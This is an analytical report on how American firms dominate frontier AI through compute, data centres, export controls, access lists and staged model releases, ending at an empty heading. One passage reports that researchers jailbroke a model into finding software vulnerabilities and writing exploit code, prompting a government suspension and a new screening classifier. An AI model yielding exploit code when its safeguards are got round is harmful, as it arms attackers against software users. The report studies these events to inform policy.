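# How Western dominance in AI development and evaluation reinforces itself, and how unequal access decides which models become standard

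## What is dominant, where, and what would make it self-reinforcing

General-purpose AI models are computer programs that learn patterns from very large collections of text, images and code, then use those patterns to answer questions, write software and carry out longer tasks. A few companies, most of them American, build the strongest models. Researchers in a few countries also write most of the tests used to compare them. People who study the industry and people who run it often describe this lead as self-reinforcing. If they are right, countries that depend on foreign models cannot expect the gap to close with time. Their position is less bleak if the lead persists but does not reinforce itself.

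In late 2026 the top frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, are closed, so people can use them only through the owner's service. On 17 November Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. All three companies are American. China leads in open-weight models, which anyone can download and then run or adapt. Developers in many countries download these models. On 3 December *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared open-weight and closed models on one scale. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337, a level that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323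 and was 177 days behind.

Most countries build neither kind. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of Stanford University's yearly AI Index, credits the United States with 50 notable models in 2025, China with 30 and South Korea with 5. Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom have one each. The list is not a complete count, because the research group Epoch AI picks the models by hand for technical advances, historical significance or citations. The chapter's web edition gives different totals, 59 for the United States and 35 for China, but the ratio of American to Chinese models is about 1.7 in both.

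### Four claims about who dominates

Writers on this subject often switch between claims about American dominance, Western dominance, joint dominance by the United States and China, and dominance by rich countries, but evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for another.

In this section, the West means the United States, Canada, Western Europe, Australia and New Zealand. Stanford HAI's chart shows that the West made 53 notable models in 2025, 50 of them American. South Korea, which is rich but not Western, made more than Canada, France and the United Kingdom combined. "Western dominance" in building models is therefore American dominance. The term "Western" may be a better fit for other advantages, such as how well models handle a country's language or reflect its values, because Britain or Australia can share in those even though American companies created them.

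A hospital in Lyon shows the difference. It is in a rich Western country, and yet if it wants one of the four top-ranked models it has to rent it from an American company, and if it wants the leading open-weight model it has to download a Chinese one. A change in an American company's prices or terms would reach it just as it would reach a hospital in Lagos. What separates the two hospitals is money, and the amount of digital text in the languages their patients speak. (Stanford HAI counts the models that Europeans make. It does not count the ones they use, so the dependence it supports is dependence at the frontier.)

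*The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, describes model production as concentrated in the United States and China. The two countries account for 80 of the 89 models on the chart, which supports this description. China's share also complicates the view of the Global North, the richer group of countries, as the producer and the Global South, the poorer group, as the consumer. Each source uses its own definition of the two groups. *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Anthony, Sharma and Noor, 2024) describes the North as the producer and the South as the consumer but places China in the South, which now makes the world's second-largest producer a Southern country.

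The evidence that rich countries dominate is stronger for infrastructure. Only 32 countries host data centres specialised for AI, according to Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide* (2026), and Africa and Latin America together hold 3% of the world's AI computing capacity. Use is less unequal. Brookings cites Microsoft's estimate that 24.7% of working-age people in the Global North used AI tools in late 2025, against 14.1% in the South. But the South has 88% of the world's population, so if its share of working-age people is similar, it already has about four AI users for every one in the North. Yadav's *Global AI* (2026) likewise finds that the largest and fastest-growing user bases for frontier systems are in India, Indonesia, Brazil, Nigeria and their neighbours, while research, computing power and investment are concentrated in a few places.

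### How a model is made, tested and adopted

Developers begin by collecting web pages, books, code and, increasingly, text written by other models. Software splits the text into tokens, the units a language model reads and writes. A token may be a whole common English word or a fragment of a rarer one. Languages with little digital text or speech to learn from are called low-resource languages, and models usually handle them worse.

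In the main phase of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token, and the training program adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch of errors. This takes compute, the processing power of specialised chips in data centres. According to Stanford HAI, leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens for more than 100 days. The resulting model can continue a text but is not yet much use as an assistant, so developers train it further on human feedback. People provide this by writing example answers, comparing rival ones or labelling harmful material. Much of this work happens far from the companies that order it. Anthony and colleagues describe contract workers in Kenya, India and the Philippines who review hundreds of items a day, some of them horrific, often with little or no counselling.

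Models are tested on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. When no simple rule works, testers may use an AI judge, a model that grades other models. Leaderboards publicly rank models by benchmark scores or by users' votes.

A developer next decides how to release the model. Of the 95 notable models of 2025 for which Stanford HAI gives a release type, 45 were available through an API. An API lets other companies' software send requests to the model, and those companies pay by the token. GPT-6.2 Astra, for instance, costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. Other developers publish the weights, which outsiders can adapt into new models, called derivatives.

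A model or test becomes a de facto standard when enough people in a field use it by default, though no authority requires it. People build software, habits and training courses around it, which makes it hard to abandon. Economists speak of path dependence when later outcomes depend in this way on early events that would be hard to reverse. Early choices about data can have similarly lasting effects. Anthony and colleagues describe how the government of Tanzania, where most roads are partly paved dirt, tried using AI tools to plan road repairs. The existing algorithms had been trained on smooth American and European roads and performed badly, so the government and its research partners labelled a local dataset by hand and trained a new algorithm from scratch.

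### The alleged loop, link by link

In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's finance chief, Friar (2026), describes a cycle in which compute produces stronger models, stronger models attract more users, and revenue from those users pays for more compute. "The cycle compounds," Friar writes. In the version this report examines, users also supply data, and the leaders write tests that confirm they are ahead.

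**Revenue buys compute.** OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, while its annualised revenue grew from $2 billion to $6 billion to more than $20 billion. Both roughly tripled each year, which is consistent with the loop, but the figures would look much the same if investors had paid for the computers in advance and customers had followed. Investors certainly fund some of the growth. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) lists private capital and commercial partnerships beside product revenue as means of growth, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, against $141 billion raised from investors. Commitments that large depend on expected revenue. A lead can still reinforce itself this way, since investors prefer the company in front, but the effect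 then depends on investors' beliefs and could fail quickly if those changed.

**Larger models that use more compute tend to beat smaller ones on many measures**, as the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes. But a much smaller model can sometimes match a larger one. Stanford HAI points to OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, which matched xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, thanks to careful selection of its training data. A capable model can also directly help to improve its successors and the systems that run them. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol helped to cut the cost of serving its models by 20%, and on Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI speed up AI research.

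**More capable models attract more users.** Scale helps too, because a developer's average cost per query falls as use grows. It pays most of its costs before the first customer arrives and little for each query after that. If a model costs $1 billion to build and one cent per query to run, the average cost is 11 cents per query at 10 billion queries and 2 cents at 100 billion. *Concentrating intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2025) finds that the leading developers currently compete fiercely, but that economies of scale may concentrate the market later.

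A follower can work around part of this. When Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, demand exceeded its computing capacity, and it stopped taking new subscriptions within three days. Krywko (2026) explains in *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* that releasing the weights is attractive in that position because other organisations can run the model on their own machines. But those organisations then collect the hosting fees and see what users do with the model, which weakens the next link for Moonshot.

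**More users generate more data**, which improves the model and draws still more users, according to *AI and the Economy* (2026). How much this matters depends on how the model learns. In the mathematical model in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026), the outcome depends on how strongly use improves quality, divided by how fast accumulated data loses its value. Rivals coexist until this ratio passes a threshold, above which the market tips towards a single supplier. The paper argues that reliance on static public text kept the industry below the threshold in its early years, and that training on human feedback and machine-made data carries it across. The market does not appear to have tipped yet, since a Chinese company publishes a model three months behind the leader, but it still could. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) identifies a first technical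 area in which closed developers can clearly outdo open models, and suggests that they might do so by training continuously on users' feedback. OpenAI has more than a billion active users who could provide such feedback.

**Tests confirm the lead.** Developers choose which benchmarks to report, as Anthony and colleagues point out, and the choice of tests can greatly change how a model compares with others. When Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the tests in its main index on 27 October, the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. Kimi K3.1 Pro came first among all models on the index's computer-terminal tasks but far behind on its expert questions. The revision may still be fair. Most of the new index relies on questions or answers that developers cannot see in advance, and *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, also found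 open models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests but only 4 to 6 on public ones. Their makers may have tuned them to the public questions, or the private tests may favour the kinds of work that closed developers' customers pay for. Testing would reinforce the lead only if being ahead gave developers more influence over the next test and that influence raised their later scores.

### A test for self-reinforcement

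A link in the loop is self-reinforcing only if a larger lead now causes a larger gain later. A widening gap does not prove this, and "widening" has more than one meaning. Suppose company A has 20 units of compute and company B has 10, and consider three ways the next year might go.

| What happens | A and B in year 1 | A and B in year 2 | Absolute gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The absolute gap grows, the ratio holds | 20 and 10 | 40 and 20 | 10, then 20 | 2, then 2 |
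| The ratio grows | 20 and 10 | 60 and 20 | 10, then 40 | 2, then 3 |
| The absolute gap is stable | 20 and 10 | 30 and 20 | 10, then 10 | 2, then 1.5 |

When both companies double their chips, the gap between them doubles too, but the ratio stays the same. A's relative lead grows only when the ratio does, and even then the lead may not be reinforcing itself, since a government might have given A the extra chips for unrelated reasons. The lead is self-reinforcing only if A would have gained less had it started with a smaller one.

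A lag in time behaves differently again. If both companies double every year, or both add 10 units a year, B always reaches A's level one year late. If A triples while B doubles, the lag grows from 12 months to about 19 after one year. A steady lag is therefore evidence against a growing ratio, but it is consistent with both companies doubling or both adding 10 units a year. To measure how unequal shares are across many countries or developers, researchers often use the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when all hold equal shares, to 1, when one holder has everything.

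Lag is the most useful of these measures for capability, because a ratio of two test scores depends on where the scale puts its zero. Raschka's lags at release show no steady trend. They are 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3, 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 175 for Amazon's Ergo. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026, and another of its estimates is three months. The 17-benchmark analysis, however, found that the gap was smallest around January 2025 and has been wider since. All of these figures compare open models with closed ones, which only roughly matches a comparison of China with the United States, and they exclude models that companies have built but not released.

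A feedback loop can also be operating when the lag is constant. Suppose each year's lead brings the leader an extra gain equal to some fraction *b* of that lead, while imitation, published research and cheaper methods let followers recover a fraction *c* of it. Next year's lead is then (1 + *b* − *c*) times this year's. If *b* and *c* are both 0.3, the lead stays constant, but the feedback would widen it as soon as something blocked the followers. If both are zero, the lead is also constant, but there is no feedback. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly distinguishes between the existence of economic feedback loops, which already operate, and their strength, which determines whether AI progress accelerates on its own. Lag figures alone cannot show whether there is feedback, so evidence is needed on the separate links in the loop, beginning with money and chips.

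## Money, chips and data centres

OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of $100 billion a year by July 2026, according to the writer Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped* (2026). Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as those two. Revenue and investment together let OpenAI and Anthropic expand their compute faster than the world's total grows, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). This can last only a few years unless AI transforms the economy.

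Neither company owns much of the hardware it uses. When a firm in Jakarta pays for Claude, Anthropic spends part of the money renting computers, mainly from Google and Amazon. Both buy chips from Nvidia and design their own. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost every leading AI chip, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make.

The suppliers become fewer along this chain. Five American hyperscalers, companies with very large data centres (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), own about 71% of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone has about a quarter, equivalent to 5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Researchers use the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, as a common unit for comparing chips of different strengths. Nvidia's chips supply over 60% of all AI compute, according to Stanford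 HAI. The last two links in the chain are Taiwanese and Dutch, so American dominance in models and cloud services depends on factories and machines that American companies do not own.

Spending on this hardware has risen quickly. Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and OpenAI pledged to spend more than $300 billion in 2025, much of it on AI, according to a New York Times article that the NZ Herald reprinted.

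### Does compute bring more compute?

Suppose two developers start with 100 and 10 units of compute, and each one's compute next year is proportional to this year's raised to a power *b*. The constant is the same for both, so it cancels out of the ratio, and the first developer has 10 times the second's compute this year and 10^*b* times as much next year.

| Value of *b* | Ratio now | Ratio after one year | Ratio after two years |
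|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 10 | 16 | 28 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 6 | 4 |

Bulk discounts, earlier access to chips and investors' preference for the leader would push *b* above 1. *b* would fall below 1 if the largest developers ran short of electricity or building sites, or if each extra unit of compute brought in less revenue than the one before.

Some figures suggest that *b* is above 1. Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers' share of AI compute rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, which means they went from owning 1.7 times as much as everyone else combined to 2.4 times. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the leading company systems grew 2.7-fold a year and the leading public ones 1.9-fold. At those rates, a tenfold lead becomes fourteenfold after a year, which corresponds to a *b* of about 1.15.

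OpenAI's growth is closer to the middle case. Its capacity in gigawatts roughly tripled in 2024 and again in 2025, while Stanford HAI reports that the world's AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Newer chips do more work per watt, so OpenAI's computing power must have grown faster than its electricity use. It probably grew as fast as the world's, or slightly faster.

The larger owners may have grown faster for reasons other than their size. Public systems depend on government budgets, which do not rise when a computer attracts users. The hyperscalers' rivals include Chinese companies, whose chip purchases the US government restricts. Under the formula, a developer with no compute would never get any, but xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, used outside money to build what is now the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The evidence supports a *b* slightly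 above 1 for the largest owners of chips since 2024 and about 1 for OpenAI, but it does not separate the effect of size from the effects of policy and investors' choices.

### Where the data centres are

The figure of 32 countries with AI data centres, which Brookings and many others repeat, comes from University of Oxford researchers. In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) examine how much AI compute is on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the companies that supply the chips. They looked at nine cloud providers, which rent computers to any customer on demand. Three are from the United States, three from China and three from Europe, and together they have about 70% of the world market.

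The researchers counted cloud regions, which are clusters of linked data centres that a provider offers to customers as one location. Providers list the chips available in each region on their websites. At the end of 2024 there were 225 regions, and 132 of them had AI chips. Those 132 were in 33 countries according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, or 32 according to the New York Times. The team's earlier census counted Hong Kong separately from China, which may explain the difference. Of the 33 countries, 24 had chips suitable for training models and 9 had only chips suited to running finished models. Brazil was the only host in South America, and South Africa was the only one in Africa.

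The European Union hosted 27 of the 132 AI regions, more than the United States (26) or China (22), but European companies operated only 6. American companies operated 87 and Chinese companies 39. Chinese companies also depended on American suppliers, as 16 of the 19 regions they operated abroad used Nvidia chips.

Ownership matters because a company has to obey its home government as well as its host. Under the US Cloud Act of 2018, American police can demand data that an American company holds in any country. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* examines 775 data centre projects outside the United States and finds that American companies operate projects that make up 48% of the total investment value. A government that pays for a local data centre may therefore gain jobs and faster connections but not much control.

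The count leaves out smaller cloud companies, private clusters such as Meta's, and government machines such as LUMI in Finland, which has 11,912 AI chips. It also shows which chips a region offers but not how many, so a region with a few chips counts as much as one with tens of thousands. Comparing countries by their number of regions can therefore be very misleading. The team's first census, from October 2023, found 27 regions with AI chips in China and only 22 in the United States (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, *Compute North vs. Compute South*, 2024). But most of the Chinese regions offered nothing newer than a chip from 2017, while eight of the world's nine regions with the H100, then the best chip, were American.

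The American lead in advanced chips has two possible explanations. New chips may reach the United States first and spread later, in which case the gap should close. Or the lead may be path dependent. On this account, cloud companies put their best machines in the United States because the first large group of developers training big models was American. Developers elsewhere then sent their training jobs there because distance barely slows such work. Demand in other countries could therefore grow without leading companies to build data centres there.

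The second census gives some evidence of path dependence. The six providers in both censuses grew from 101 to 126 AI regions in a little over a year, but the number of host countries rose only from 30 to 32 or 33. Argentina, Chile and Peru were hosts in the first census but not in the second, either because providers withdrew old chips there or because the researchers applied a stricter definition.

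Cloud services in general are spreading faster. According to S&P Global (2026), five Middle Eastern countries together have 16 cloud regions, up from 7 in 2021. It also reports that Oracle plans one in Kenya and two in Morocco. These would be the first in Africa outside South Africa, though a cloud region need not contain AI chips.

### Why estimates of national shares disagree

Epoch AI counts computing power instead of sites. It estimates where chips went from customs and production records, and who owns them from company accounts and analysts' figures. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* converts Epoch AI's ownership estimates into units of electrical power.

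| Source | What it measures | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford count, in ITPro | AI cloud regions by location, end of 2024 | 20% | 17% |
| Oxford count, in the NZ Herald | AI cloud regions by operator, end of 2024 | 66% | 30% |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | Performance of known AI supercomputers, 2025 | 75% | 15% |
| Epoch AI | Computing power of chips since 2022, by destination | 72% | About 10% |
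| Epoch AI | Computing power by owner, end of 2025 | Over 70% (five companies) | Just over 5% |
| Europe 2031 | Electrical power of AI chips | Not given | About 11% |

The American share rises from 20% in the first row to 72% in the fourth mainly because American sites are larger and have better chips. The two Epoch AI figures for the United States are nearly equal only by coincidence, since the hyperscalers own many chips abroad and other companies own many in the United States.

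China's share is less certain. The 5% figure leaves out smuggled chips and any that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in chips equal to 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, a median in a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. If the world had about 20 million H100-equivalents, the median would raise China's share from about 5% to about 8%. The share is also higher when measured by electricity use, because China's chips use more power for the same work. Staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026) warn that the Chinese figures in Epoch AI's separate data on computing clusters are a lower bound, since they cover only verified systems. All the measures of computing power are consistent with a Chinese share between 5% and 15%, and on any of them the United States has several times as much.

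The divide is even wider by income. The World Bank reports that in June 2025 high-income countries had 77% of the world's capacity in data centres that rent out space, upper-middle-income countries 18%, lower-middle-income countries 5% and low-income countries less than 0.1%.

### China's chips and American controls

China has plenty of electricity but is short of chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the country's largest, has only 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the centre cost $6.4 billion and has the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s, or about $79,000 per H100 equivalent.

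Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are much weaker, so its output is equivalent to 880,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Nvidia's lead in the number of chips sold is smaller, and is narrowing from more than five to one in 2025 to about four to one in 2026. Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor. If it could use only Chinese-made memory, its output might stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. The gap is smaller per dollar. Nvidia's B300 does about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, but the two companies' chips may be equal in how much data they can move per dollar, which matters more for some work.

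US export controls cause part of this gap. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China, and in 2023 it extended the restrictions to two weaker chips Nvidia had made to comply with the first rules. Controls on chipmaking machines also limit what Huawei's manufacturing partner can produce. Washington could cut off China's access to these chips only because American companies designed them and friendly countries helped to make them, so the United States used its existing lead to extend that lead. This feedback depends on political decisions, which a government can reverse.

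The argument over export controls depends on how fast China could build its own replacements. A Council on Foreign Relations analysis supports keeping the controls. By its estimate, selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. The argument against a ban is that it protects Huawei's home market. Huawei has already overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of AI computing power, and it expects $12 billion in revenue from AI chips this year, Tom's Hardware reports. But Huawei lacks good software. Chinese developers still prefer Western chips when they can get them, according to Epoch AI, because the programming tools for Chinese chips are unstable and poorly documented. Large sales at home would give Huawei the money and users to improve its tools.

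Chinese companies could also avoid the controls by renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. Since 19 November 2026 a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot AI expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to these data centres entirely. Such a delay would be strong evidence that compute drives capability, although Moonshot has an interest in making the rule look harmful.

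So far, the compute gap has produced a surprisingly small gap in capability. If the United States has about seven times China's compute, and compute grows 3.3-fold a year, China is about 20 months behind in hardware. Yet Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a closed American model after only about three months. National totals are a poor guide to what one developer can use, and followers can copy methods that leaders had to discover. Even so, a country with a tenth of the world's chips can apparently stay close behind if it concentrates them in a few capable companies, though most countries have far less than that.

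### What it costs to rent from abroad

A developer in a country without AI data centres can rent computing power abroad. The World Bank describes compute as highly tradable across borders and estimates that the United States accounts for 87% of the world's cloud computing exports. Renting usually makes more sense than building a data centre that would be half unused, but it is still more expensive in several ways for a developer in Nairobi or Córdoba than for one in California.

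Price is the most obvious barrier to access. If a machine with eight AI chips rents for $20 an hour, a month of continuous use costs $14,400. That is a tenth of an engineer's annual salary at a company that pays $144,000, but a full year's salary at one that pays $14,400. If the second company earns its revenue in a currency that loses a fifth of its value against the dollar, its bill rises by 25% in that currency.

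How much delay matters depends on the task. A signal through optical fibre takes at least 120 milliseconds to travel from Nairobi to Virginia and back, which makes no difference to a training run lasting weeks but is noticeable in a spoken conversation with an AI assistant. Moving data can be a bigger problem, since uploading 10 terabytes at 100 megabits per second takes more than nine days. Qhala, a Kenyan startup building a model for African languages, rents data centres outside Africa, and its staff fit as much work as they can into the morning, when most American programmers are asleep and data moves faster.

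Developers may also have to wait for access to AI chips. Experts told Lehdonvirta and colleagues that some cloud regions have so few that only a limited number of customers can use them at once. A nearby region may therefore be full while a distant one has chips available.

A shortage of computing power can make itself worse. Nicolás Wolovick, a computer scientist at the National University of Córdoba, runs one of Argentina's most advanced AI computing centres in a converted room with ageing chips. He told the New York Times that his best students regularly leave for the United States or Europe, where they can get better chips. Microsoft says it chooses sites for data centres largely by demand, electricity and skilled labour. When skilled people leave, a country loses both labour and demand, so companies have less reason to build there, and more students then leave. This is one of the few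 parts of the cycle with evidence of how a shortage causes a larger one, but that evidence comes from interviews, and nobody has measured how many people leave for this reason.

Cassava, an African technology company, is trying to change this with a $500 million plan for five data centres. It expects them to meet only 10 to 20% of the region's demand for AI, and at least 3,000 startups have expressed interest. That much unmet demand suggests that shortages of money and electricity limit African data centres more than a lack of customers does.

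### What could slow the cycle

Cheaper training helps followers reach a given level of capability, as the Allen Institute's small OLMo model showed. But leaders can use the same methods, and if a new technique halves everyone's training costs, a leader with ten times the compute of its rivals still has ten times as much. Cheaper methods close the gap only if the extra compute brings the leader little benefit, or if users are content with a less capable model.

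The falling cost of running models has a similar effect. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold. If competition turns such gains into lower prices, a hospital or school with a fixed budget can do much more with AI, even if the largest developers stay just as far ahead.

New investors could change how compute is divided among countries. Europe 2031 lists announced data-centre projects of at least a gigawatt each in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil, totalling almost 24 gigawatts. It forecasts that countries outside the United States, China and Europe will have about 11% of the world's compute by the end of the decade. The Gulf and India would gain most, and none of the projects listed is in Africa. Many of the projects may be delayed or never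 built, and the war in Iran could disrupt investment from the Gulf. Publicly funded compute, covered in a later section, is smaller.

Debt is the limit most likely to affect the leaders. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, Reuters reported in November, and the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the financial system. Fixed obligations speed up the cycle when revenue grows but can stop it when revenue falls. Suppose a developer earns $50 billion a year and owes $40 billion of it for compute under long contracts. A 20% rise in revenue would double the money left for expansion, from $10 billion to $20 billion, while a 20% fall would leave nothing. The owners of the chips would then need other customers, probably at lower prices, and developers who cannot afford the chips today might be able to use them.

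## Who is allowed to use the best models, and at what price

A company in Nairobi that cannot afford its own data centre can still rent a finished model, but only if the developer serves its country and accepts its owners, the developer has released the model beyond a few chosen partners, no government has blocked the sale, and the company can pay. Country lists and ownership rules mostly shut out rivals of the United States, while staged release and government orders can also shut out its allies. Price matters most in poor countries.

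### Lists of countries and rules about owners

OpenAI publishes a list of the countries where it supports its API, and it may block or suspend accounts that use or resell the service anywhere else. Anthropic's similar list, *Where can I access Claude?*, includes Burundi and Chad, two of the world's poorest countries, but not China, Cuba or Belarus. Afghanistan is on OpenAI's list but not on Anthropic's. Whether a country is listed therefore depends less on its income than on law, politics and each company's view of the risks.

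Chinese companies got around Anthropic's list by using Claude through subsidiaries in other countries. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) formally bars organisations whose ownership puts them under control from an unsupported region, wherever they operate. This includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such regions. If a Chinese company owns 60% of a software firm in Singapore, that firm may not use Claude, even if a locally owned competitor can.

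Anthropic's security reason for the rule is that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. Its competitive reason is that Chinese companies could train their own models on Claude's answers, which is called distillation, and then compete with American and allied companies. Distillation helps companies that are behind catch up, so stopping it would help the leading companies stay ahead. It is unclear how well the rule works, because Anthropic has to find out who ultimately owns each customer.

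### Release to selected partners

Developers sometimes give a new model to a few organisations before anyone else can buy it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of software flaws that hackers could use to break into computers. Anthropic gave it to a small group of mainly American companies so they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools. The European Commission, the EU's executive, spent weeks asking for access without success, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*.

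In early June Anthropic expanded this programme, Project Glasswing, from about 50 organisations to about 200, in more than 15 countries. Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners*, citing the Financial Times, names 15 countries with new partners. Twelve are Western, the others are India, Japan and South Korea, and none is in Africa or Latin America.

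The security case for staged release is strong, and some of the benefit reaches organizations without access. If a partner repairs a widely used program, a hospital in Accra that installs the update is safer too. But the hospital cannot use the model to check software it wrote itself. Paul Timmers, a professor at KU Leuven and former Commission official, told The Parliament Magazine that selective distribution creates "a bottleneck for access to this power". Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* promised to expand access further in the United States and overseas, and said a wider release would need better safeguards against misuse.

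### The June 2026 order

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It also gave a small number of Glasswing partners Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Three days later, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

The US Commerce Department issued the order, an American official confirmed to Bloomberg (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). It was an export control, a legal restriction on what companies may supply to foreigners. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls it the first known American use of such powers against a particular AI model. The firm also warns that such an order can affect a customer's staff.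 For example, if a Texas company's coding tool sent requests to Fable 5, letting an Indian engineer in its Texas office use the tool could count as an export.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

The government's letter cited national security but gave no details. Officials had learned of a jailbreak, a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The wider fear was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would misuse such models, according to *US eases ban on AI model Mythos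 feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters report published in the South China Morning Post.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow and that other public models could find the same flaws. The company argued that applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

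Anthropic's later tests supported part of the objection. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could reproduce the code that exploited one of them. Kimi is Chinese, so the order did not keep these abilities from China. But Anthropic had a commercial interest in that finding, and the tests covered only the technique in Amazon's report. Officials could reasonably have worried about a broader jailbreak that would unlock the model's full hacking ability. Nobody had found one, but Anthropic thinks someone eventually will.

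The shutdown affected several foreign public bodies. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) lists NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, among those that lost access. ENISA, however, may only have been promised access. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that Anthropic was about to admit the agency to Glasswing, but a source at ENISA said in Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* that this was not yet confirmed. Rieger's *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models* (2026) reports that Canada's government had gained access to Mythos earlier in June.

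Some early testers, including the American companies Dragos and Cisco, kept access to the older Mythos Preview (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*). Britain is a close US ally, but when its prime minister's office asked the White House for an exemption, it was told there was "zero chance", The Next Web reports.

Access returned in stages, with American organisations first.

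| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Public release | A small number of partners |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Nobody | More than 100 US organisations approved |
| 30 June | US lifts the controls | US lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Users worldwide | Selected US organisations, with talks on wider access |
| 10 September | Users worldwide | EU confirms that ENISA has access |

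*US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reports that the American organisations approved on 26 June included major companies and government agencies. Fable 5 returned with a new classifier, a program that screens requests. The classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

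The government could influence access without a formal order. Also on 26 June, OpenAI delayed the public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. It limited the model to a small group of vetted partners and gave the authorities those partners' details.

### Who can use the restricted models now

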